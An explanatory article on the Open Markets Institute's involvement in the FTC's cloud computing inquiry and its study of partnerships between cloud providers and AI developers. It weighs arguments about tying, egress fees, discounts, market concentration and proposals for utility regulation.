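# The Open Markets Institute and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiries into cloud computing and AI partnerships

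## The institute, the agency and the market they were arguing about

The Open Markets Institute is a research and advocacy group in Washington that campaigns against monopoly. In 2023 and 2024 it took part in two inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce American antitrust law. The first concerned cloud computing, the business of renting out computing power, storage and software over the internet. The second concerned AI partnerships, in which a cloud provider invests in a company that builds large AI models and supplies it with computing power, without buying it. Both inquiries centred on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The institute argued that their dominance in cloud computing was helping them gain power over AI.

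### The Open Markets Institute

The institute began as a programme inside New America, a Washington think tank, where by its own account the team spent eight years studying market concentration. Its director, Barry Lynn, worked at New America for 15 years and wrote two books there on corporate power, *End of the Line* (2005) and *Cornered* (2010), according to ProMarket's short biography, *Barry C. Lynn*. The break came in the summer of 2017, after Lynn publicly criticised Google. Washingtonian (2019) reported that Google's top executive, a major donor to New America, complained to the think tank's president, and that Lynn was out within days. *‘Censored’ by Google, Barry Lynn Doubles Down on Anti-Monopoly Crusade* (Morris, 2017) was more guarded about the cause and described what appeared to be political pressure. By September 2017 Lynn's team had set up on its own. The institute therefore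 already had a history of conflict with one of the companies the FTC was studying, which is useful context for its filings but does not affect whether their arguments are right.

The institute takes no corporate sponsorship and is funded by foundations and individual donors. The Open Markets Institute's *Funders and Supporters* (2021) lists the Knight Foundation in the top band, at $1 million or more, and the Hewlett, Kauffman and Nathan Cummings foundations in lower bands. Two of the three donors who gave $500,000 or more are anonymous, so outsiders cannot fully check where the money comes from. The Ford Foundation's *General Support* grant was $715,000 for the two years to September 2026. The institute is small compared with the companies it opposes. InfluenceWatch's *Open Markets Institute* profile puts its 2022 revenue at about $3.95 million and its expenses at about $2.94 million.

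The institute's general outlook explains much of its interest in AI partnerships. Since the 1980s American enforcers have judged mergers and business conduct largely by their effect on consumers, and particularly on prices, an approach called the consumer welfare standard. Lynn (2017), in *The Consumer Welfare Standard in Antitrust*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, traced the standard to the legal scholar Robert Bork's 1978 book *The Antitrust Paradox* and to the Reagan Justice Department's 1984 merger guidelines. He compared those guidelines with the 1968 version, under which the department would probably oppose a company with 15 percent of a highly concentrated market buying a rival with as little as 1 percent, and would not normally consider the defence that the merger made the firms more efficient. The 1984 guidelines dropped most of those fixed limits and treated efficiency as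 the main benefit of mergers. Lynn counted the word "price" eight times in the 1968 guidelines and 114 times in the 1984 ones.

Lynn wanted to bring back a law aimed at the structure of markets. He argued that if enforcers kept power dispersed and markets open, they would not need to manage prices, wages or innovation directly. By Lynn's account, mid-century policy varied by industry. It let manufacturers grow very large provided that each faced at least three or four other large rivals, and it tried to keep retail, farming and banking divided among many owners. Network industries such as the telephone got the strictest treatment. The public had to own or regulate them, they could not discriminate between customers on price, and they could not integrate vertically, meaning that the owner of a network could not also own businesses that depended on it. A cloud provider that rents computing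 to AI developers while building its own AI models is in much the position that this last rule was meant to prevent.

Many antitrust scholars think this asks too much of the law. Lynn quoted the economist Carl Shapiro, who accepted that stronger enforcement would modestly reduce income inequality but thought it unwise to bring income distribution into antitrust analysis. Lynn replied that focusing on efficiency and low prices is also a choice of one political outcome over others, and that enforcers need not make political choices because Congress made them when it wrote the statutes. Unlike Lynn, Hovenkamp (2026) describes the mainstream as based on economics, aimed only at protecting competition, and long accepted by the courts. He contrasts it with a growing populist faction that wants antitrust to protect democracy from the political power of large firms. The institute would probably accept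 most of that description except the word "populist", since the Open Markets Institute's *Democracy and Ideology* page calls anti-monopoly law "fundamentally political in nature".

Suppose a cloud provider gives an AI developer money and cheap computing, and the developer's chatbot gets better and costs less. An enforcer in the mainstream tradition would ask whether the deal is likely to weaken competition later on, and might well not challenge it without good evidence that it would. Lynn would already count the developer's dependence on the provider as a large part of the harm.

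### What the FTC can ask and what it can publish

A request for information is the milder of the FTC's two instruments. The agency publishes a set of questions, which anyone may answer voluntarily. When FTC staff announced the cloud request in 2023, they invited users of cloud services, academics, civil society groups and industry to comment on any issue related to the cloud, particularly market power, practices that affect competition, and security. Respondents could choose which questions to answer, and the staff asked them to leave out anything confidential because the comments would be public. The resulting record is open but lopsided, since companies need not hand over their contracts and the people who write in tend to have a stake in the answer or, like the institute, a settled view of it.

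Section 6(b) of the FTC Act gives the agency a much stronger power. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, the FTC may order a company to answer specific questions in writing about its organisation, conduct, management and relations with other companies, under oath if the Commission so decides. The company can petition the agency to narrow or cancel the order. If it fails to comply, the FTC can go to court, and after a notice of default and a thirty-day grace period the company owes a penalty for every further day, as the FTC (2025) explains in a memo on its powers. The agency does not need to suspect wrongdoing, because it can use 6(b) orders for broad studies with no specific law-enforcement purpose.

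The FTC may publish what it learns this way where that serves the public interest, but it has no authority to publish trade secrets or confidential commercial and financial information. It can share such material with other law enforcement agencies that agree to keep it confidential. In the study of AI partnerships, the staff therefore aggregated or anonymised much of what the companies had given them, so readers often learn what a cloud provider wrote in an internal document but not which provider wrote it.

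Neither instrument settles whether anyone broke the law. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) has a disclaimer to this effect on its cover, and states that its views are those of the staff and not necessarily the Commission's. To bring a case, the Commission needs "reason to believe" that a violation has occurred. It can then issue a complaint and argue the case before an administrative law judge, with an appeal to the full Commission and then to a federal court, or it can ask a court directly for an injunction.

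### The layers of the cloud and of AI

Cloud customers can get computing capacity within seconds of requesting it, without having to buy, install, power and cool their own servers. *Generative AI Concerns Fuel Federal Trade Commission Scrutiny of Cloud Services* (Montoya, 2023), an article in the institute's newsletter, sorts what customers rent into three overlapping layers. At the infrastructure layer, they get computing and storage and install their own software on it, as an AI developer does when it rents servers fitted with AI chips. The platform layer adds tools for building and running applications on the provider's machines; Montoya's example is Netflix, which relies on Amazon Web Services for its basic operations. At the software layer, customers get a finished product, such as Microsoft's Office 365 or Google's Workspace.

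The FTC staff used a different scheme for AI, with four layers: chips, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. By January 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were present in all four.

| Layer | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Trainium and Inferentia | Maia 100 | Tensor Processing Units |
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services | Azure | Google Cloud Platform |
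| Data and models | Own models; investment in Anthropic | Own models; investment in OpenAI | Gemini models; investment in Anthropic |
| Applications | Rufus shopping chatbot; Bedrock | Copilot in Microsoft 365; Azure AI Model Catalog | AI Overviews in search; Vertex AI |

AI chips perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Developers need them for training, when a model learns from data, and for inference, when the finished model responds to a user. The three companies do not sell the chips they design, so customers have to rent them through the designer's cloud. Software can also tie customers to one make of chip, because programs written for it may not run on another. CUDA, Nvidia's platform for its own chips, works with no others.

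The third layer requires enormous amounts of text and other material. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which the staff converted to roughly 11 trillion words. Developers then fine-tune a model, for example by having people rank its answers, which takes a good deal of paid labour. Companies whose platforms host what users write and upload have a ready supply of data that others must license or collect. At the top of the stack, Bedrock, Vertex AI and Microsoft's catalogue let business customers use a range of models, including those of other companies, without training their own. The delivery company DoorDash used Bedrock to build its voice assistant.

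The three companies operate in every layer but do not control every layer. Nvidia and AMD also design chips, and both rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all build leading models. The three companies' lead is easiest to see in the cloud layer, which is also the layer an AI developer finds hardest to do without.

### Why AI developers rent

Part of the reason is cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected that to rise to $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. A developer with that much money would still need a working data centre, and someone has to find the site, get the permits and build it. Training splits the calculation among many chips that must pass results to one another quickly, so the building needs specialised networks as well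 as cooling and a great deal of electricity. Developers also need computing power after training, because answering each user question takes more of it.

A developer that spends less on all this risks a worse model. One cloud provider in the FTC study wrote that the quality of AI results had come to depend mostly on how much computing a developer could use in training. Even developers that rent computing have not always been able to get enough. Press reports in 2023 described developers waiting months for servers with AI chips. Three years later, *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026), a blog comparison of the three providers, still described all of them as short of capacity.

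### Market shares and spending

In May 2023, Montoya put the three companies' combined share of the worldwide cloud market at 65 percent. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 61 percent, according to estimates from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that Haranas (2026) reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Amazon had 26 percent, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent. A year earlier the shares were 29, 20 and 13 percent, so Google has been gaining largely at Amazon's expense.

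The combined share has barely moved. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61 percent in the third quarter of 2023, 62 percent a year later and 63 percent the year after that. Over the three years to 2026, quarterly spending on cloud infrastructure rose from $68 billion to $168 billion. The gap between Montoya's 65 percent and today's 61 is not good evidence of a decline, partly because Synergy has changed how it treats Microsoft, according to a footnote in its *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3*. The institute can fairly point out that three companies have kept about three-fifths of a market that more than doubled, though a sceptic can reply that shares are shifting quickly among them.

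The list also has new names, some of them AI developers. SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI earlier in 2026, has 3 percent, Anthropic has 2 percent and OpenAI about 1 percent. These figures measure the companies' sales, not who owns the machines, so Anthropic and OpenAI may still depend on their investors' data centres. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some consolidation to follow.

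Staying in this market takes heavy capital spending. The figures the FTC staff collected are from 2024, before the market doubled. In the second quarter of that year, Microsoft spent $19 billion, nearly all of it on cloud and AI, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $13 billion. Amazon spent $30.5 billion over the first half of the year. Very few companies could match these sums, which supports the institute's view that the market is hard to enter. But the three companies would have less reason to spend so much if they weren't worried about losing business to one another.

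### The sequence of events

The FTC opened its request for information on cloud computing in March 2023 and took comments until 21 June. In January 2024 it sent 6(b) orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet about their partnerships, and the companies supplied information through September. Staff in the FTC's Office of Technology published a report on the partnerships in January 2025.

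## The 2023 cloud computing inquiry and the institute's case against the large providers

On 22 March 2023, FTC staff published 20 questions in the *Solicitation for Public Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*. The first ten were about competition. Staff asked whether customers could negotiate their contracts, whether providers tied or bundled cloud services with other products, and whether customers could understand and control their spending. They also asked how providers' use of open-source software affected competition, whether AI products would run on any cloud, and what it cost to switch. The other ten questions were about security, including how far parts of the economy relied on a handful of providers and who had to respond to a breach. The FTC later extended the comment deadline from 22 May to 21 June.

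On 11 May the agency also held a public panel with five outside experts, who disclosed their interests at the start (FTC, 2023). Salil Deshpande, a venture capitalist, had investments in companies that the cloud providers' practices harmed, in companies that benefited from those practices, and in funds that held Amazon, Google and Microsoft shares. Frédéric Jenny, a French economist and former competition official, drew on a study commissioned by CISPE, a trade body for European cloud infrastructure companies.

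Neither the 23 June issue of the Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2023) nor the 6 July issue, which opened with Jain (2023), *President Biden Sees Antimonopoly as One of Three Pillars of Bidenomics*, mentions a comment by the institute in the FTC's docket, FTC-2023-0028, though the institute may still have filed one. The best guide to its thinking at the time is Montoya's newsletter article of 25 May, though much of the article reports the panel. The institute itself claimed that dominance of the cloud was helping the three companies control generative AI, and it added one of the article's two examples of tying, which concerns a Google AI model. The panellists had raised the other example, about Microsoft Teams, and the points about discounts, lock-in and open-source software. Montoya does not always report them accurately.

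### Tying and software licences

Jenny gave the panel the standard account of how tying works. Some companies sell both business software and cloud infrastructure, and customers need the two to work together. A company that is strong in software but faces tougher competition in infrastructure can offer its software only to customers who store their data on its cloud. It can also bundle the two by charging those customers less for the software or making it run better for them. Rivals that sell only infrastructure can't make a similar offer. The tie may protect the software business too, since a rival that grew large in infrastructure might later move into software.

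Montoya's two examples fit this unevenly. The first, which Jenny had also mentioned, is the link between Office 365 and Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and video service. Montoya wrote that Microsoft required Teams users to subscribe to Office 365. A stronger complaint is that many businesses already pay for Office and have less reason to buy Slack or Zoom if Teams comes with it. The second example is Google's announcement that it would sell access to PaLM, then one of its most powerful AI models, only to developers who used its cloud. That would win Google many customers only if PaLM was clearly better than the alternatives, and Google had the smallest cloud of the three. CCIA, a trade association, noted in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2023) that Amazon and Google both let cloud customers choose among models from several companies.

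The panel also heard a more specific complaint about software licences, which Montoya left out. Jenny said that in 2019 Microsoft began making Office 365 customers buy their licences again if they stored their data on another company's cloud, and gave no technical reason. Customers told him that Oracle's terms could make its database software ten times as expensive on another company's infrastructure. He also said that when Microsoft lost an infrastructure contract, it sometimes offered the customer Azure free with their next software renewal.

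These accounts come from a study that Microsoft's competitors paid for, but others made the same complaint. Google told the FTC that businesses faced restrictions and surcharges when they moved Microsoft software to Microsoft's main cloud rivals, and Amazon had made similar criticisms, according to Inquirer Business' *Tech companies including Google gripe about unfair cloud practices*. Two trade associations that opposed a crackdown on the cloud also agreed. NetChoice (2023) told the FTC that competition was strong but that lock-in by some providers was the greatest single threat to it. CCIA accused "legacy" software companies of using their strength in older products to trap customers in their clouds. Amazon and Google belong to both associations, so it is no surprise that the criticism fell mainly on companies like Microsoft and Oracle.

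This only partly supports the institute's case. The institute tends to treat Amazon, Microsoft and Google as a bloc, and here two of them were complaining to the government about the third. But they were describing the kind of conduct the institute was worried about, in which a company uses its power in one market to gain an advantage in another.

Jenny was cautious about remedies. He recalled that competition authorities had once made Microsoft offer a version of its software without the media player, and that nobody wanted it. He said economists still lacked a good method for distinguishing bundles that customers like from those that shut out rivals.

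### Discounts for committed spending

Under Amazon's enterprise discount programme, as Deshpande described it, a customer that commits to spending, say, $1 million gets large discounts on Amazon's own cloud products. Until shortly before the panel, other companies' software bought through Amazon's cloud marketplace came with no discount. Amazon then began giving half the usual discount on that software, up to a limit. Montoya wrote that customers got up to 50 percent off such software, which makes the programme sound much more favourable to outside sellers than it was.

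Suppose the commitment earns 20 percent off, and Amazon's database and a rival's both have a list price of $100,000. The customer pays $80,000 for Amazon's and $90,000 for the rival's. The rival has to cut its list price by about 11 percent to match Amazon's price, even if its database is equally good and costs no more to run. Under the older terms, it would have had to cut by 20 percent.

A commitment also discourages customers from moving work to another cloud, because money spent there does not count toward the sum they have promised. Several commenters told the FTC that minimum-spend contracts pushed customers to buy everything from one provider even when others had better versions of some services. NetChoice listed "predatory discounting" among the methods of lock-in, though it insisted that the market as a whole was competitive.

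Volume discounts are common in other industries, and customers who get them pay less. They become a problem for competition when Amazon discounts the services a customer must buy from it only if the customer also buys services available elsewhere. Neither Montoya nor Deshpande said how large the discounts usually were or how many customers took them, so it is hard to judge how many sales rivals lost this way.

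### Egress fees

Cloud providers generally let customers bring data in for free but charge them to take it out. Montoya, citing reports, put the fee at 5 to 20 cents a gigabyte. At those rates, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) to a competitor cost $50,000 to $200,000. Storing it with Amazon cost about $23,000 a month at the May 2023 list price of 2.3 cents a gigabyte, so leaving cost roughly as much as two to nine months of storage. A company might pay that once to leave a bad supplier, but it could hardly pay it every month to keep copying data between two clouds.

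The fees also affect where customers run their software. Deshpande said data has "gravity" because once a company's data is in one cloud, it makes sense to run the applications that use it there too, and each new application makes leaving harder. He said Amazon did the same on a smaller scale within its own cloud, where it charged customers for moving data between its data-centre zones when they used another company's service but waived the charge when they used Amazon's.

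The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that urged the FTC to be careful about intervening, defended the fees. ICLE argued that moving data costs money in both directions and that providers recover the whole cost by charging for outgoing data. The published prices varied with distance, which is consistent with that argument. Google charged 1 cent for roughly a gigabyte sent between two of its North American regions and 8 cents for one sent to most other continents. But cost recovery doesn't explain why providers charge only for outgoing data, and a provider that wanted to make leaving expensive would charge the same way. Frank Nagle of Harvard Business School, another panellist, accepted that transfers were not free but thought the providers were probably charging more than they cost.

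However, Montoya exaggerated in reporting that the panellists said transfer costs led most companies to stay with one provider. Nagle told the panel nearly the opposite, citing a 2022 survey in which about 80 percent of companies used Amazon's cloud, 80 percent used Microsoft's and 40 to 50 percent used Google's. ICLE and CCIA cited another survey, in which 70 percent of companies that used the cloud had more than one provider.

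These figures show that most customers use more than one company, but they are little evidence of whether a customer can move a particular piece of work. A firm might run its website on Amazon and its email on Microsoft and be unable to move either at a reasonable price. Abby Kearns, a technology executive on the panel, pointed out that customers can write applications to run on any cloud, though she agreed that large stores of data remain expensive to move.

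In early 2024 Google, Amazon and Microsoft each stopped charging these fees to customers who take all their data out and leave for good, so moving the petabyte in the example would now cost such a customer nothing. Nie and Tasin (2025) write in *What the EU Needs to Do to Challenge Big Tech Cloud Dominance* that the European Union's Data Act has added pressure on the companies to drop the fees. The Open Markets Institute complained in *Cloud & AI Development Act*, its 2025 submission to the European Commission, that the Data Act's ban on fees covers only full exits. A customer who wants to keep using one cloud and send some data to another can still be charged. Such customers arguably matter more for competition, since few companies will move everything at once.

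### Open-source code

Open-source companies often give away their program and its source code, and earn money by selling support or a fuller version. Deshpande described three ways in which cloud providers, led by Amazon, cut into that income. A provider can sell the free program as a service and give nothing back to the company that maintains it. It can "fork" the program, or copy the code and develop it separately, as Amazon did with software from a company called Elastic. Or it can build a closed product that copies the program's interface, the set of commands other software uses to work with it, so that customers can switch without rewriting much of their own code.

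According to Deshpande, the last of these is what happened to the database company MongoDB. Montoya wrote that Amazon had used an older version of MongoDB's code, but Deshpande said Amazon took the interface. The difference affects how bad the conduct looks, because building a compatible product takes more work than reselling someone else's. A compatible product may also be good for customers, who get a second supplier.

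Another panellist, Steven Weber of the University of California, Berkeley, objected that many open-source licences allow commercial use and that developers choose their licences. Deshpande agreed that Amazon had broken no law and said he had never called its conduct illegitimate, only aggressive. He was concerned about its effect on licensing. Ten years earlier he had told the companies he invested in to use permissive licences, and he now advised against them. If many developers do the same, customers will have less free software that runs on any cloud, and switching will get harder. CCIA had a good counterexample in Kubernetes, a program for running applications across many machines. Google made it open source, and more services based on it now run on Amazon's cloud than on Google's.

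### The case that the market is competitive

ICLE argued more broadly that prices had fallen too far for the market to have serious problems. Amazon's basic storage price dropped from 14 cents a gigabyte per month in November 2010 to 2.3 cents in May 2023. One academic study that ICLE cited, covering 2009 to 2016, found that Amazon's quality-adjusted prices for computing fell by about 5 percent a year until the end of 2013 and by 10.5 percent a year afterwards. The faster decline began just as Microsoft had started posting its cloud prices online. This is good evidence that the large providers were competing effectively, at least then.

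It is weaker evidence about the years since. ICLE acknowledged an industry estimate that Amazon's average price for on-demand computing rose 23 percent in 2022, while Microsoft's fell 9 percent. It doubted the estimate's method and noted that a chip shortage had kept computing prices flat elsewhere too. The institute now relies on profit margins instead. Its European submission cites research that puts the dominant providers' margins at a steady 20 to 40 percent, which the institute regards as proof of weak competition. Prices can fall while margins stay high if costs are falling too, so both sides' figures may be right.

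ICLE also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which measures market concentration by adding up the squares of each company's percentage share. Early in 2023 Amazon had 32 percent of the cloud infrastructure market, Microsoft 23, Google 10, Alibaba 4 and IBM 3. The squares of those shares add up to 1,678. The total rises to 2,462 if a single company holds the remaining 28 percent, but only to 1,706 if 28 companies split it equally. Both totals counted as "moderately concentrated" under the merger guidelines of the time. In December 2023 the agencies lowered the threshold for "highly concentrated" from 2,500 to 1,800. ICLE's deliberately pessimistic total of 2,462 would exceed the new threshold, while the more realistic 1,706 would fall just below it.

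Industry groups also argued that the cloud is only part of a larger market. ICLE said it made up 7 to 12 percent of worldwide spending on information technology, and pointed out that Dropbox, the file-storage company, had left Amazon to build its own infrastructure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) called the sector "flush with competition" and saw no new role for the FTC in how companies store, use or secure data. Using its own servers may well be a realistic alternative for a business that needs to store payroll records, but it is much less realistic for an AI developer that needs thousands of scarce chips, and the institute was mainly concerned with AI.

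### From separate complaints to a public utility

Other critics of the large providers were already asking for more than the institute's newsletter did. In *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, written for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, Vipra and Myers West (2023) argued that concentration in the cloud was feeding concentration in AI, and that policy had to deal with every layer of computing at once. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an advocacy group, urged the FTC to consider separating Amazon Web Services (AWS) from the rest of Amazon, and then separating AWS's infrastructure from the other cloud products it sells.

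Two years later, the Open Markets Institute took a similar position on all three companies. Its *Engineering the Cloud Commons*, by Max von Thun and Claire Lavin (May 2025), argues chiefly that cloud computing has become as essential as electricity or telecommunications and that governments should regulate it as a utility. Under its proposals, a dedicated regulator would audit providers, test how well they would cope with a failure, and make it easier for customers to move data and connect services across clouds. Providers would have to serve everyone on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have to sell their cloud businesses, and governments would move some of their own spending to smaller providers and fund computing for researchers and start-ups. In a Financial Times article, *Cloud computing is too important to be left to the Big Three*, von Thun called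 separating the cloud businesses from their parent companies the most ambitious of these steps.

The European submission describes how such rules might work. Providers would have to publish their prices, show that these were proportionate to cost and offer them to all customers. The rules would also ban egress fees, anticompetitive tying, and discounts or credits tailored to individual customers. They would cover nearly every practice Montoya described and stop a cloud provider from giving a favoured AI developer cheap computing that it denied to others.

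The argument draws heavily on Lynn's view that the owner of a network should not compete with the businesses that depend on it. It also rests on the danger of relying on a few companies, for which the evidence is mixed. The institute cites the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, but that began with a faulty update to security software on Windows machines, so it shows the risk of many organisations using one product more than the risk of a few companies dominating cloud computing. The Google Cloud outage of June 2025, which took down Spotify and other services, is a better example.

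Separation would be harder to carry out than the comparison with electricity suggests. High Scalability's *The Cloud is Not a Railroad* argues that there is no natural line between a cloud platform and the services on it, because the services are what customers are buying. This is a serious problem for ILSR's plan, which requires such a line. The Open Markets Institute avoids the problem by proposing that each cloud business be sold off whole. But an independent Amazon Web Services would still sell its own database alongside those of other companies, so some of the conflict of interest would remain.

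Price regulation seems the weakest part of the plan. To judge whether a price is proportionate to cost, a regulator has to know what the service costs to provide, and cloud providers spread the cost of buildings, chips and networks over hundreds of services that change constantly. If the regulator sets prices too low, providers will build less capacity when customers already have too little. A ban on individual discounts could also stop a smaller provider from winning a large customer with a special offer. Analysys Mason's *The European telecoms regulatory framework* (2024) concluded that telecoms-style regulation does not suit the public cloud, which is unsurprising because the report was written for Amazon Web Services. But Nie and Tasin, who wrote after a roundtable held with the institute, also preferred to try lighter rules first and keep utility regulation in reserve. One of their experts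 warned that when a regulated service and a commercial one share costs, even separating their accounts is difficult.

### What the FTC did with the comments

The FTC received 102 comments, most of them at least partly about competition. In its summary, the FTC listed software licensing, egress fees and minimum-spend contracts as the most frequent themes. Staff also noted that cloud services can give small businesses better security than they could manage alone, although providers and customers are sometimes unsure which of them is responsible for a given safeguard. Staff attributed all these points to commenters without saying which they accepted, and ended with more questions, including whether there were signs that cloud markets were less than fully competitive.

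The agency has since studied AI partnerships and then, according to press reports, opened a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft in November 2024 that included its cloud and software licensing businesses. The study addressed a problem that Weber had raised at the panel in May 2023. Weber thought it sensible for cloud companies to invest in AI start-ups, but worried about investments made in credits that the start-up could spend only on the investor's cloud. The start-up would then build its models around that cloud's technology, and the longer this went on, the harder it would be to run them anywhere else.

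## The 2024 study of AI partnerships and the institute's statement on it

On 25 January 2024 the FTC began to look into deals of the kind that worried Weber. It sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, Amazon's with Anthropic, and Google's with Anthropic. The commissioners approved the study by three votes to none, and each company had 45 days from receiving its order to respond. The FTC asked for five kinds of information:

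- the agreements, and the strategic reasons for making them
- how each partnership worked in practice, including decisions about new products, rights to govern or oversee the partner, and the subjects of regular meetings
- analysis of the deals' effect on competition, including market shares, competitors, and prospects for sales growth or expansion into new markets
- competition for the products and services that generative AI requires
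- whatever the companies had told other governments in related inquiries

The agency also asked about exclusivity and how the partnerships affected decisions on prices, personnel and access to products, Rappler reported. A cloud provider that can influence whom a developer hires and what it charges may have much of an owner's control, even if its stake is small. William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, thought the orders also signalled to the industry that the agency was watching and would be prepared if it later decided to act.

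### Why merger review could miss these deals

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before completing certain large acquisitions. Lent, Martino and colleagues (2024) write in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Partnerships, Signaling Intensified Focus on Emerging Tech*, a note for clients of the law firm Skadden, that the three investments totaled more than $15 billion but that the companies did not have to report them because of how they were structured. The reporting rules mostly concern purchases of voting shares, assets or control, so an investor that takes a non-voting minority stake may not have to report it.

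Such a deal can still be illegal, because Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions, including purchases of part of a company, that may substantially lessen competition, whether or not anyone had to report them. But the agencies have to learn the terms some other way, and by then the companies may have been working together for years. Late in Donald Trump's first term, the FTC had used its 6(b) power to study a similar gap, the acquisitions that the largest technology companies had not had to report.

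Partnerships are also harder to assess than mergers, because the effect of an investment depends on its terms, which an outsider can't tell from its size alone. Suppose a cloud provider buys a fifth of an AI developer. The stake may not matter much if the developer can still rent computing from anyone and sell its models to anyone. But it could weaken competition in both cloud computing and AI if the developer must use only the investor's cloud and show the investor its new models months before anyone else.

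Matt Stoller of the American Economic Liberties Project, another anti-monopoly group, called the partnerships "quasi-mergers". In the group's *FTC Hones in on Big Tech’s Quasi-Mergers with AI Firms* (2024), he argued that the large companies knew they could not buy the top AI developers and were finding ways to exert influence without a formal acquisition.

US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) complained to the agencies about deals in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the start-up, as Nvidia did with the chip company Groq. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson announced on 16 January 2026 that the agency would investigate such deals.

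### Lynn's statement

The FTC sent its 6(b) orders only to the five companies, but the institute responded to the study with a press release, *Open Markets Applauds FTC Investigation into Big Tech’s Generative AI Partnerships*, which consists mainly of one paragraph from Barry Lynn. Lynn was "thrilled" that the FTC had acted promptly. He took the study as a sign that regulators in the United States, Europe and Britain were "paying attention to our warnings" and to those of other public interest groups. The warning was that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were already in a position to dominate AI "up and down the tech stack", at every layer from chips to applications. He concluded from earlier digital monopolies that governments should "strike at the root" and that the public must set the rules for AI.

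Lynn used "the root" to mean monopoly power itself, rather than the separate harms that follow from it. According to a note below his statement, the institute had asked American and European enforcers to separate the platforms from ownership of AI technologies.

Lynn gave no evidence about the partnerships, such as contract terms or a case in which a cloud provider had used its stake in a developer against a rival. He also did not identify a law that the companies might have broken. This is understandable in a short statement about an inquiry that had barely started, but it means his claim about dominance depends entirely on the institute's earlier work.

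His claim that regulators were paying attention is easier to support. On 15 November 2023 the institute held a conference in Washington with the AI Now Institute. The Open Markets Institute's account of the day, *AI and the Public Interest*, lists FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya, an FTC associate director and a senior Justice Department antitrust official among the speakers. Bedoya said he was trying to understand the commercial relationships between AI model companies and their suppliers of computing and data. Ten weeks later he voted for the orders. In a December 2023 letter to the White House, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2023), the institute and ten other groups cited the institute's report and asked the administration to explore structural separation.

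It is much less clear that the institute changed what regulators did. FTC staff had published their own concerns about competition in AI in June 2023, and Britain's competition authority had published a study of AI models that September. Two days after the conference, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within days Microsoft had offered him a job. Regulators could see from these events that the companies' partnership mattered, so they had little need for an advocacy group to point it out.

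### From computing power to control of AI

The institute released its main report on AI, *AI in the Public Interest* (2023), on the day of the conference. In it, Lynn, Max von Thun and Karina Montoya argued that a few large technology companies had already used their monopoly power and co-opted other companies to put themselves in a position to control AI. A month earlier, von Thun had made much of the same argument in more detail in *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* (2023).

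The study starts from the point that very few companies have the computing, chips, data and expertise to train a leading model, so a start-up has to get computing from a cloud provider. In return, the provider gets access to the start-up's models. When Amazon announced its investment in Anthropic in September 2023, Anthropic agreed to build, train and run its models on Amazon's cloud and chips, and to give Amazon's engineers privileged access to the models. Von Thun compared such deals to an insurance policy, because Amazon can still profit from Anthropic's models if its own fail.

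The large companies can then put their preferred AI into products that people already use, as Microsoft did with Office and Google with its search engine. A newcomer with an equally good model cannot reach customers this way. Von Thun expected that once other businesses depended on the same few companies for both computing and customers, those companies would raise fees, hide rival products and develop AI to suit their own interests, such as by increasing screen time and collecting more personal data.

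The report's main figure on computing, which Iyer (2023) quotes in *The AI Supply Chain*, is that Google, Amazon and Microsoft control over two-thirds of a global cloud market worth $600 billion a year. The share and the total seem to describe different markets. Two-thirds is close to the usual estimates of the three companies' share of cloud infrastructure alone, but Synergy's estimate of infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2023 is equivalent to about $270 billion a year. The $600 billion presumably includes a great deal of finished software, which many other companies sell. If this is a mistake, it exaggerates the size of what the three companies control but does not affect the point that an AI developer has few places to rent computing.

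The report also said that Nvidia had a near monopoly on designing chips for training large models, and that TSMC made 90 percent of those chips. This supports the argument that computing is scarce, but it fits less well with Lynn's claim that three cloud providers will dominate every layer, since all three buy from Nvidia.

The argument is weakest in its last step, from control of AI to harm. *Allowing big tech to monopolize AI is risky business* (Price, 2023) lists the harms the report described, including misinformation, addiction to online services, surveillance of employees and excessive fees for sellers. Monopoly plainly helps a company charge excessive fees. But companies that compete for attention also have reasons to make their products addictive, and more competition could make addiction worse. Von Thun's best answer is that rules against such conduct work better when the companies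 lack the power to evade or weaken them.

### What only the contracts could show

Much of this was public in 2023, including market shares, the cost of training and the use of OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products. But the argument depends on how much power each partnership gave the cloud provider, which outsiders could not establish.

A developer that rents from Amazon because Amazon's offer is the best this year is an ordinary customer. To show that it depends on Amazon, one has to know whether it may use other clouds, how much it has promised to spend and what happens if it leaves. Influence is also hard to establish, because a minority shareholder might have a veto over important decisions or no say at all. "Privileged access" might mean getting a model a few weeks early or getting a copy of it. Even the contracts would not show whether a provider withholds chips from its partner's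 rivals. The FTC would need the provider's records of who asked for capacity and who got it.

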